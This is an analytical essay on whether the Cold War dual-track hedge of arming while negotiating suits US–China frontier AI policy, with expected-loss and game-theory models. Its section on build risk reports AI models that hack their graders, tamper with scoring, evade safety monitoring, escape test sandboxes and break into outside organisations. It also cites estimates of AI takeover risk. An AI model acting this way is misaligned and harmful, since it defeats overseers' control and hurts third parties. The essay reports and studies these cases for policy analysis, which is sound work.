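# Where Cold War arm-and-negotiate hedging fails as a model for frontier AI

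## What was the arm-and-negotiate hedge, and why do people want to apply it to AI?

An arm-and-negotiate hedge is a policy of building up a capability while offering to limit it. A government adopts it when it cannot tell whether a rival will bargain in good faith. If talks work, both sides give up weapons, and if talks fail, the government is already armed. The clearest case is NATO's decision on 12 December 1979 to deploy new medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe unless talks with the Soviet Union made them unnecessary. Historians call this the dual-track decision.

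Several American writers, some of them former officials, now recommend a similar policy towards China on frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. They think the United States should keep competing to build these models while negotiating with Beijing about the worst dangers. Whether this policy would work for AI depends on what made it workable for missiles.

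### The dual-track decision

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace its older medium-range missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, with the SS-20. The history in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) explains why the new missile caused alarm. The SS-20 was accurate, and its crews could hide it and move it quickly. It carried three independently targetable warheads, while its predecessors carried one, and it could hit targets across Western Europe from 5,000 kilometres away.

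NATO had no land-based missile of that range. The two superpowers were by then roughly equal in intercontinental weapons. West German officials in particular worried that, as a result, an American president might hesitate to answer an attack on Europe with missiles fired from America, and that Soviet leaders might come to count on that hesitation.

Western governments disagreed about what the SS-20s were for. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) includes a declassified State Department analysis from August 1979, whose author rejected the view that the SS-20 went far beyond any rational defensive need and attributed it to traditional Soviet ideas about protecting the homeland. Later Soviet accounts also differ. A missile tester remembered the SS-20 as a replacement for obsolete equipment, while a general remembered it as a breakthrough that let Moscow "hold all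 of Europe hostage", which Burr suspects was exaggeration after the fact.

In August 1978 officials in the Carter administration compared four responses: a reinforced status quo, missiles alone, arms control alone, and an "integrated" policy of both. They recommended none outright, but they listed much milder drawbacks for the integrated policy than for the others. They thought the status quo would do nothing for West German confidence, and that missiles alone might damage relations with Moscow generally.

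The allies wanted the combination for different reasons. State Department officials thought that the West German government needed arms control as "cover" for accepting missiles at all. British diplomats worried instead that arms control would become "an excuse not to go ahead", and pointed out that NATO would bargain from weakness while it had no comparable missiles. So the two tracks held the alliance together as well as putting pressure on Moscow. NATO already had a parallel formula of defence and dialogue, which Colbourn (2020), in *Debating détente*, traces to the Harmel Report, an alliance policy statement of 1967.

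On the arming track, NATO's (1979) Brussels communiqué called for 108 launchers for the Pershing II, a ballistic missile, and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, all with single warheads, for a total of 572. The United States would also withdraw 1,000 other nuclear warheads from Europe. On the negotiating track, ministers backed an American offer of talks on equal limits for both superpowers' land-based missiles of this class, and they insisted that any limits be "adequately verifiable". They promised to re-examine how many missiles NATO needed in light of concrete results from the talks. Lunn and Williams (2019), in *The Demise of the INF Treaty*, cite a blunter version of this promise, that NATO was willing to "halt, modify or reverse" the deployment in return for a concrete agreement.

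Deployment was due to start in December 1983, which left four years for diplomacy. The two sides spent little of that time in formal talks, according to the State Department's chronology. Moscow at first refused to meet unless NATO revoked its decision, and dropped that demand only in July 1980. Preliminary discussions began in Geneva that autumn, and the two governments agreed on formal talks in September 1981. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero-zero" offer, under which the United States would give up its Pershing IIs and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled every SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. The Soviet Union wanted to limit each side to 300 missiles and aircraft, with British and French nuclear forces counting toward the Western total.

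On 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles reached Europe, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on them. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* quoted a statement by the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, that his country considered further participation "impossible". Reagan replied the same day that the United States was willing to resume at once (Reagan Library, 1983). There were no talks on these missiles in 1984, and the deployments went ahead in West Germany, Italy and Britain.

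Negotiators met again in March 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, agreed to a global ceiling of 100 warheads per side on such missiles, with none in Europe. By July 1987 Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate these missiles entirely, along with shorter-range ones. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, almost eight years after the NATO decision. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years of its entry into force in June 1988.

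They destroyed 2,692. The table in the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) breaks the figure down by type:

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889, of which 654 were SS-20s | 677: 234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles |
| Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The well-known total overstates how many of the weapons in the original dispute were eliminated, because more than 1,100 of the missiles belonged to the shorter-range class, which the negotiators added late. The American figures also do not match the 1979 plan, partly because NATO had counted Pershing launchers, while the treaty covered every missile, including those in storage.

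### How the hedge is supposed to work

The reasoning behind the hedge starts with a government that has to choose a policy without knowing whether its rival would keep a bargain.

| Policy | If the rival is sincere | If the rival is not sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate only | Both sides limit their weapons | The rival arms, and the government has no answer |
| Arm only | An arms race that talks could have prevented | The government has an answer |
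| Arm and negotiate | Talks succeed and the weapons go | The government has an answer |

In both columns the bottom row is at least as good as either of the others, so the government can act without first deciding whether its rival is sincere. Announcing the weapons before deploying them also gives the rival a reason to bargain, since an agreement is the only way to stop the deployment. NATO's planners counted on this, arguing in a September 1979 report that deployments on the proposed scale would provide "the necessary incentive" for serious Soviet negotiation. Burr judges that they were wrong, and how far the missiles produced the treaty is still open to argument.

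The table rests on two unstated assumptions. One is that arming has little downside in itself. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is insincere, *L* the loss from facing such a rival unarmed, and *c* the downside of arming. Adding the arming track to the talks is then worth it when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For NATO, *c* consisted of money, political trouble at home and worse relations with Moscow. These were real but small compared with the loss of Western Europe, so even a modest *p* was enough to justify arming.

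The other assumption is that arming does not turn a sincere rival into an insincere one. The historical record supports this assumption less well. Burr writes that Soviet leaders saw NATO's plan as a threatening escalation, and that after it some in Moscow felt they had nothing left to lose by invading Afghanistan. Soviet willingness to deal also changed over time. Moscow walked out of talks under Andropov, then signed a treaty under Gorbachev. The arming track protected NATO while it waited for that change.

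*Good Fear, Bad Fear* (van Hooft and Ellison, 2023), a study of how Europe might draw Russia back into arms control, uses the dual-track decision as one of its cases. It distinguishes a "good fear" that makes an adversary negotiate from a "bad fear" that makes it escalate. Good fear comes from weapons that a state can add in steps, so that the adversary sees its position gradually worsening and has time to stop this by negotiating. Bad fear comes from a sudden, all-or-nothing threat, especially to the survival of the state or regime. Van Hooft and Ellison add that a state must hold some advantage that it is willing to give up.

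NATO was unsure whether it was willing to trade away its new missiles. Lutsch (2020), in *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, quotes an internal alliance report which held that arms control must be "a complement to, not a substitute for" the missiles. This implied that NATO needed some missiles whatever Moscow did. Yet the member governments lacked the political will to rule out an outcome of zero missiles, which is what they got in 1987. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The imbalance of terror*, the historian Susan Colbourn writes that allies who had endorsed the zero option panicked once it looked achievable, and that the prospect terrified the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. A government that offers to trade away weapons it wants as insurance risks losing them, because its rival may accept.

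### The case for a hedge on AI

Americans debating China and AI start from a similar ignorance. Many specialists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. They also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. A deal is possible if Beijing shares these worries, but if it doesn't, an American government that held back to get one might only lose its lead, meaning how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually measured in months.

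The evidence on Beijing's attitude is mixed. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes the only official dialogue on AI safety that the two countries held under President Biden, in 2024. Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. McGuire, who ran US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council in those years, concludes that China treats such talks as a way to catch up. But that same year, both governments agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and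 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An agreement to talk is weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere government would have signed it too.

A hedge appeals to people who look at this record and cannot decide. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) call for "a dual-track strategy", almost the same language used in 1979. They argue that China will have very powerful AI whatever Washington does. Export controls slow China down, but it has plenty of skilled engineers, and Washington cannot keep it from acquiring more computing power forever. They add that each tenfold increase in computing power yields much less than a tenfold gain in performance, so the United States cannot count on staying ahead through scale. If both countries are going to have dangerous systems, each has an interest in the other's precautions. They conclude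 that the United States should compete hard while negotiating safeguards against catastrophe, avoiding both "naively trusting Chinese overtures on safety" and treating AI as purely zero-sum.

They also propose a way for each government to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. The governments would probably have to track compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They cite as precedents the nuclear hotlines, the superpowers' arms control agreements, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests.

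Brundage and Werner do not cite NATO's 1979 decision, and their plan keeps the hedge's insurance but lacks its most distinctive part. NATO threatened to deploy certain missiles by a certain date unless it got an agreement, whereas Brundage and Werner attach no such condition to American AI development. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, because a frightened leadership might cut corners on safety or even go to war. They are trying to avoid what van Hooft and Ellison call bad fear.

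McGuire's proposal is closer to the original. Writing before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, he wanted talks confined to safety, together with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls, which he thought could stretch the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that if China were that far behind, it would see even modest limits on American AI as worth negotiating for. Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, advised Trump around the time of the summit to coordinate narrowly on a floor, covering the use of AI as a weapon and runaway systems, and to "compete without restraint" above it. *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026), a RealClearWire opinion piece from the same month, grants that Beijing is untrustworthy but denies that this matters much. It argues that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s required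 only a shared belief that having no agreement was worse than having a flawed one, not trust.

Some analysts want the arming track alone. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, and argues that the greater that power, the more a state loses by limiting itself under a treaty that its rival breaks. This argument concerns the right-hand column of the table and does not show that the left-hand column is empty.

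### What a comparison with missiles can teach

Scholars have drawn lessons for AI from nuclear history for years, and critics have objected for nearly as long that the two technologies are too different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for guidance on governing AI and sorts them by the problem they address: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

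The similarities these works cite are broad. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. The differences are more specific. AI is software, changes much faster, and is hard for outsiders to monitor. Private companies dominate its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear work from early on. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

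Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, and sometimes because of them. Researchers use it in three ways that do not require a close match. They borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues reworked mutual assured destruction into a theory of rivals who deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They widen the range of proposals that people will consider, by pointing out that statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body. They also learn which policies will not work for AI, by identifying features it lacks that made those policies succeed for nuclear weapons.

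The last use suits the dual-track decision best. The hedge ended in a treaty, so it is useful to know which features of the missiles that result depended on. Hatz repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that a sample of one supports few firm conclusions, and some features of the 1979 case may have been incidental. Still, van Hooft and Ellison, working on a different problem but partly from the same history, reach overlapping requirements: something to give up, weapons that come in steps, and time for the rival to respond.

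Five conditions stand out, and the sections that follow test each of them against frontier AI.

1. The missiles were safe for their owner as long as nobody fired them. Half a million people gathered in Amsterdam in October 1981 to protest against nuclear weapons, but what such crowds feared was war. Nobody thought that assembling a Pershing II might by itself devastate the country that assembled it. The name here for a danger of that kind is build risk: the chance that developing a technology causes a catastrophe even if nobody intends to use it as a weapon.

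2. Each side could count the other's missiles and check the count. A missile has a range, a launcher and a location. The two governments exchanged lists of all three when they signed the treaty, and inspectors then went to look.

3. Governments owned the weapons, so the leaders who made the bargain could carry it out. Even so, allies complicated matters. West Germany had 72 older Pershing IA missiles that lay outside the talks, and Chancellor Helmut Kohl had to promise separately, in August 1987, to dismantle them.

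4. The technology moved slowly enough for diplomacy. Negotiators lost more than fifteen months to the Soviet walkout and came back to the same problem. The Pershing II, the ground-launched cruise missile and the SS-20 all appear in NATO's communiqué of 1979, and all three are in the treaty of 1987.

5. Both sides could trade the weapons away. NATO could scrap its new missiles and still have American intercontinental forces behind it, however much Thatcher disliked the exchange, and the Soviet Union kept its own. Neither country's economy depended on the missiles, so giving them up had a military price and almost no other.

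## Is arming still insurance if building the technology can itself cause the catastrophe?

A missile in its silo mainly threatens the enemy, which is why arming had such a small downside for NATO. An advanced AI system might endanger everyone, including the country that built it, because its developers could lose control of it during training or testing, before any government had decided to use it against a rival. Arming could then cause a disaster at least as bad as falling behind, and whether it is still worthwhile depends on how large the risk from building the system is.

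AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues that nuclear weapons need human operators, while a superintelligence (an AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work) would act by itself. Anyone who wants to win the race because such a system would overpower national militaries also has to accept that losing control of it would be catastrophic.

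### How development could go wrong

Developers train an AI model rather than programming its behaviour line by line, and much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score is only a proxy for what the developers want. If a model can score well on a programming exercise by tampering with the test, training will make tampering more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking.

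A model that learns to cheat on training tasks can start to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that its models had cheated on before, or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. Researchers then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on real incidents. It broke out of a simulated test environment, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. However, Anthropic had set out to produce a badly behaved model, and it does not think that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour.

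The company's ordinary training runs are more relevant to an arms race. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could vet them. In February it had discarded three days of training for a model called Mythos Preview, after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. A lab that thought a rival was about to overtake it might not take the time to do this.

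The danger increases if AI systems take over building their successors. A flaw in one model could then affect the code, training tasks and safety tests for the next, and people would have less time, and perhaps less ability, to notice it. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares the problem to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult". It is hard to say how close AI systems are to taking over this work. In September 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as still far from replacing the company's researchers, and Anthropic had not measured any sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI.

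Speed makes all of this harder to manage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race gives safety researchers less time to learn from each model. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.) If a race doubles the speed of development, each model is the newest for only half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Testing also loses much of its value if the race keeps a lab from stopping when the results are bad.

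Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to do some of the research, so racing speeds up the solution as well as the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this for technical problems. But many of the precautions are political, and better models do little to speed up legislation or a treaty.

### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026 two leading labs disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during testing. OpenAI announced on 21 July that models it was testing for hacking skill had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to help them complete the test. According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), one of the models was unreleased and more capable than OpenAI's newest product. Hugging Face had reported the break-in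 a week earlier without knowing who was behind it.

Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had accessed real computer systems without permission. It found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026). In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests.

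None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, and the tests were unusual. Anthropic had deliberately run its models without their normal safeguards against hacking and had told them that their environment was simulated, so they may have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. But the incidents fit the definition of build risk on a small scale, because outsiders were harmed while the developers were only evaluating their models.

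OpenAI similarly wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. In September it had to stop again after an agent in a training run reached the internet despite the company's restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

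The pauses are evidence that a lab will stop when something goes wrong, but also that it may not fix the problem the first time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace it. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed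 the letter.

The views of the rest of the staff are less clear. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count that put the signatories at about 4% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Pachocki went further than the letter, writing in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

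The starkest warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on people's ratings and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Lecturing in Toronto in November, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He thinks the odds are something like a coin flip if development goes as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the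 next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

These are one person's judgements, and Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he admits few people share his view that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He thinks a rival could steal whatever the labs develop now, and that the labs would then find it very hard to slow down even if their models were going wrong. A government that builds as a hedge under those conditions may be arming its rival as well as itself.

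Anthropic's assessments of its own models are much less alarming. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as "low rather than very low". Anthropic said the recent incidents had made it less certain. It gave Opus 5.5 the same rating three weeks later. It rated the risk from Mythos 5.2, released in November, as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

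Anthropic sets out the reasoning in its *Risk Report* (2026). It argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example if models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as the models grow, or if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside scrutiny has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the independent evaluator METR, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied on the company's report alone and call their work "relatively lightweight".

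Anthropic and Christiano could both be right, because they are largely estimating different things. Anthropic's rating applies to existing models with their current safeguards, while Christiano's estimate covers future models from every developer. Christiano's question matters more for an arming track that is supposed to last for years, but it is much harder to answer with evidence.

Other people doubt the danger altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and argue that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The July incidents count against this argument, because the models did their damage in testing, before anyone had trusted them with anything. Some critics of the pacing letter think its signatories want profits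 or are deluded. Talk of dangerous power may well help to sell a product, but disclosing the Hugging Face attack led state attorneys general to investigate OpenAI, so publicity seems an unlikely motive for the disclosure.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is among the most pessimistic, says experts are split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90%. Because these estimates are so far apart, it is more useful to ask how high the risk from building the technology would have to be before arming stopped making sense.

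### When arming stops paying

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. A government must decide whether to build advanced AI. Its rival will race regardless with probability *q*, and will otherwise stay out. *L* is the loss from being unarmed against a racing rival, and *C* is the loss that everyone shares in a catastrophe. Each builder has the same build risk, *r*, and the risks are independent, so the chance of a catastrophe when both build is 2*r* − *r*². The government's expected losses are then:

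| | Rival races (probability *q*) | Rival stays out (probability 1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Government stays out | *rC* + (1 − *r*)*L* | 0 |
| Government builds | (2*r* − *r*²)*C* | *rC* |

Building pays when the loss it saves in the first column outweighs the loss it adds in the second, after weighting each by its probability. That simplifies to:

*q*(1 − *r*)(*L* − *rC*) > (1 − *q*)*rC*

The term 1 − *r* on the left is the chance that the rival's project does not itself cause a catastrophe. In that case, the government saves *L* by building but takes on a further risk worth *rC*. The right side covers building against a rival that would have stayed out, where the government takes the same risk and gains nothing. When *r* is zero, the right side is zero and arming is always the better choice, which is close to NATO's position.

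Now let *L* be 40 and *C* be 100, so that falling behind is 40% as bad as a catastrophe.

| Build risk *r* | Arming pays if *q* is above about |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 25% | 69% |
| 35% | 92% |
| 40% or more | never |

At a build risk *r* of 2%, the hedge works much as it did in 1979, and a slight suspicion of the rival is enough to justify arming. At 25%, the government has to be fairly confident that the rival will race. Once *r* reaches 40%, the government's own project endangers it at least as much as the rival's lead would, and it should not build even if the rival is certain to race. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America can't pause because China won't. He may be right about China, but his conclusion also requires *r* to be less than *L*/*C*.

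People will disagree about how bad human extinction would be compared with Chinese domination. If a rival is certain to race, someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad should stop arming once the risk that building the technology causes extinction reaches 10%. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad would find arming worthwhile at any risk short of certainty.

Christiano's figures cover all developers together, so they are not values of *r*. If two equal and independent builders accounted for the whole danger, his 50% estimate would imply a build risk of about 29% each, and arming would be worthwhile only if *q* were above about 80%. His 10% estimate for the coming year would imply a build risk of about 5% each and a threshold of about 13%. The case for arming therefore depends heavily on whether his slower or faster scenario is right.

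The example makes three assumptions that favour arming. Building costs no money, the two sides lose nothing from their rivalry if both build and no catastrophe follows, and a sincere rival does not build even if the government arms, though in practice it might well start. The example also assumes that AI has no benefits of its own, which counts against arming.

Assuming that the two projects' risks are independent also makes arming look worse, and this may be the assumption that matters most. American and Chinese labs use similar methods, so their systems might fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, either both projects cause a catastrophe or neither does, so joining a race that is already under way adds no danger. The threshold at a build risk of 25% then falls from 69% to about 45%. At a build risk of 40%, arming becomes the better choice if *q* is above about 63%, whereas under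 independence it never was. The true correlation is probably somewhere in between, because two labs may share a flawed method but each can also make its own mistakes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first model the case for racing as its supporters see it, as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes. Racing is the better choice here whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because even the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate a rival that could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. With these changes, a side whose rival holds back does just as well by holding back too.

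In this table, a side whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by staying out, so racing is never worse than restraint and is sometimes better. Their case against racing therefore depends on arguments outside the table, chiefly that a rival is less likely to race if the other side holds back. They also suggest in a footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination, which in the example above means a lower *L*/*C*. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, since they think no such rival exists. They argue against a policy of putting speed first, but a government could build more slowly and accept a smaller lead in return for a lower *r*.

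### Nuclear weapons also endangered their owners

Missiles and bombs posed some danger to their owners even before anyone chose to fire them. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. A government engineer who later studied the accident concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. On 9 November 1979, a month before the dual-track decision, a training program running by mistake on American warning computers falsely indicated a huge Soviet attack. In September 1983, two months before the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

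According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at between one in three and even, close to Christiano's coin flip. Governments kept their weapons anyway, so a supporter of the hedge can fairly say that they have accepted this sort of danger before.

Accidents like Goldsboro are the weaker part of this reply. An explosion there could have killed a great many people in North Carolina, but the United States would have survived. At Heilbronn in January 1985, a Pershing II rocket motor caught fire while soldiers were handling it and killed three of them, but no nuclear warhead was involved. NATO already had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, so 572 more added little to the risk of accidents.

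False alarms could have destroyed both countries, so they are a much better parallel. But they were dangerous because two armed sides were watching each other, so in the example that danger would appear only where both sides build. It might be large enough to make arming a mistake, and many of the protesters of 1981 thought it was, but it doesn't make arming more dangerous when the rival stays out. Build risk is present even then, because a country with no rivals at all could still lose control of its own AI.

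Manhattan Project physicists faced this question when they considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it would not. Later weapon designers sometimes miscalculated, and the Castle Bravo test of 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. Still, the physicists understood the reactions well enough to predict roughly what a bomb would do. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a more capable model will do, and have to rely largely on tests. Biological weapons are a closer match because making them can itself cause harm, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 showed.

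AI differs from Cold War arms partly in kind, because it could ruin its builder without a rival or a war, but how much this matters to the hedge depends on how large that risk is. If the build risk is around 2%, arming is still reasonable insurance, since governments have tolerated higher risks. At 25%, arming is a gamble that needs strong evidence about the rival to justify it.

Even a low figure is less comforting than it looks, because a country that wants to stay level with its rival in AI has to keep building new models, each with its own risk. NATO, by contrast, could leave a missile in place once it was deployed and wait for Moscow to change its mind. If each generation of models carries an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance over ten generations is about 18%, and under the example's assumptions the threshold for arming rises from about 5% to about 51%.

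## Does a shared danger make rivals hold back or race harder?

A rival that could lose control of its own AI has reason to be careful, and if both governments are frightened enough, perhaps neither will race. Nuclear deterrence seemed to work this way. American and Soviet leaders both knew that a nuclear war would ruin their countries, and neither side started one.

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to test whether the lesson carries over to AI. A worse catastrophe makes restraint easier in some of their models and has no effect in others, and under one set of beliefs it speeds up the race. The models show which assumptions a government relies on when it builds AI while offering talks, but they don't predict what Washington and Beijing will do, because the results follow from payoffs that the modellers chose.

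*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winner was. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if a rival wins safely. The more the team hates that rival, the closer this middle score is to 0.

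According to *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams and extra enmity can both make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can tell that taking slightly more risk would put it in front.

However, the model cannot test the lesson of nuclear deterrence, which is supposed to work because catastrophe is much worse than losing. In the model, no disaster is worse than losing to a rival one hates completely. Later modellers allowed for disasters much worse than losing.

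### When the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two governments that each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes most or all of the prize, but if the system is unsafe, both countries suffer equally. Tan sets no limit on how bad the catastrophe can be and finds that its size makes no difference.

In the simplest version, the second government gets nothing. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the investment needed to deploy, *r* the chance that deployment causes a catastrophe, and *C* the loss to each country if it does. The expected payoffs are:

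- going first: (1 − *r*)*V* − *rC* − *I*
- coming second: −*rC*

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the catastrophe term, *rC*, and leaves (1 − *r*)*V* − *I*. A government therefore does better by going first whenever (1 − *r*)*V* is greater than *I*, whether *C* stands for a bad recession or the end of civilisation.

If, for example, *r* is 25% and *I* is 1, each government prefers going first to coming second once *V* passes 1.3. But *V* must pass 4.7 if *C* is 10, or 34.7 if *C* is 100, before deploying is better than nobody deploying. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because each government in it deploys a system that it expects to do it more harm than good. A worse catastrophe raises the upper threshold but not the lower one, so the region grows.

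In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a government that waits survives, so its payoff from waiting is 0 rather than −*rC*. The catastrophe term therefore doesn't cancel when striking is compared with waiting, and a bigger catastrophe makes a first strike less attractive. A shorter version of the argument, written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that mutually assured destruction is "no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition".

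This comparison assumes that the other nuclear power will also hold its fire. A leader who believed that enemy missiles were about to launch would have faced a choice much more like Tan's. The difference between the two cases therefore depends less on the technology than on what each government expects its rival to do if it waits.

The cancellation also depends on the chance of catastrophe being the same whether or not a government goes first. Suppose the chance is *a* if the government races and *b* if it holds back, and let *G* be everything else it gains by racing. It should race if:

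*G* > (*a* − *b*)*C*

Tan's result is the special case in which *a* equals *b*. If a second racer adds risk, *a* is greater than *b* and the catastrophe matters again to the decision to race. For example, two independent projects that each have a build risk of 25% together have a 44% chance of causing a catastrophe. Joining a rival's race would add 19 percentage points of risk, and with *C* at 100, *G* would have to be more than about 19 to justify it. If the two risks are fully correlated, Tan's result still holds.

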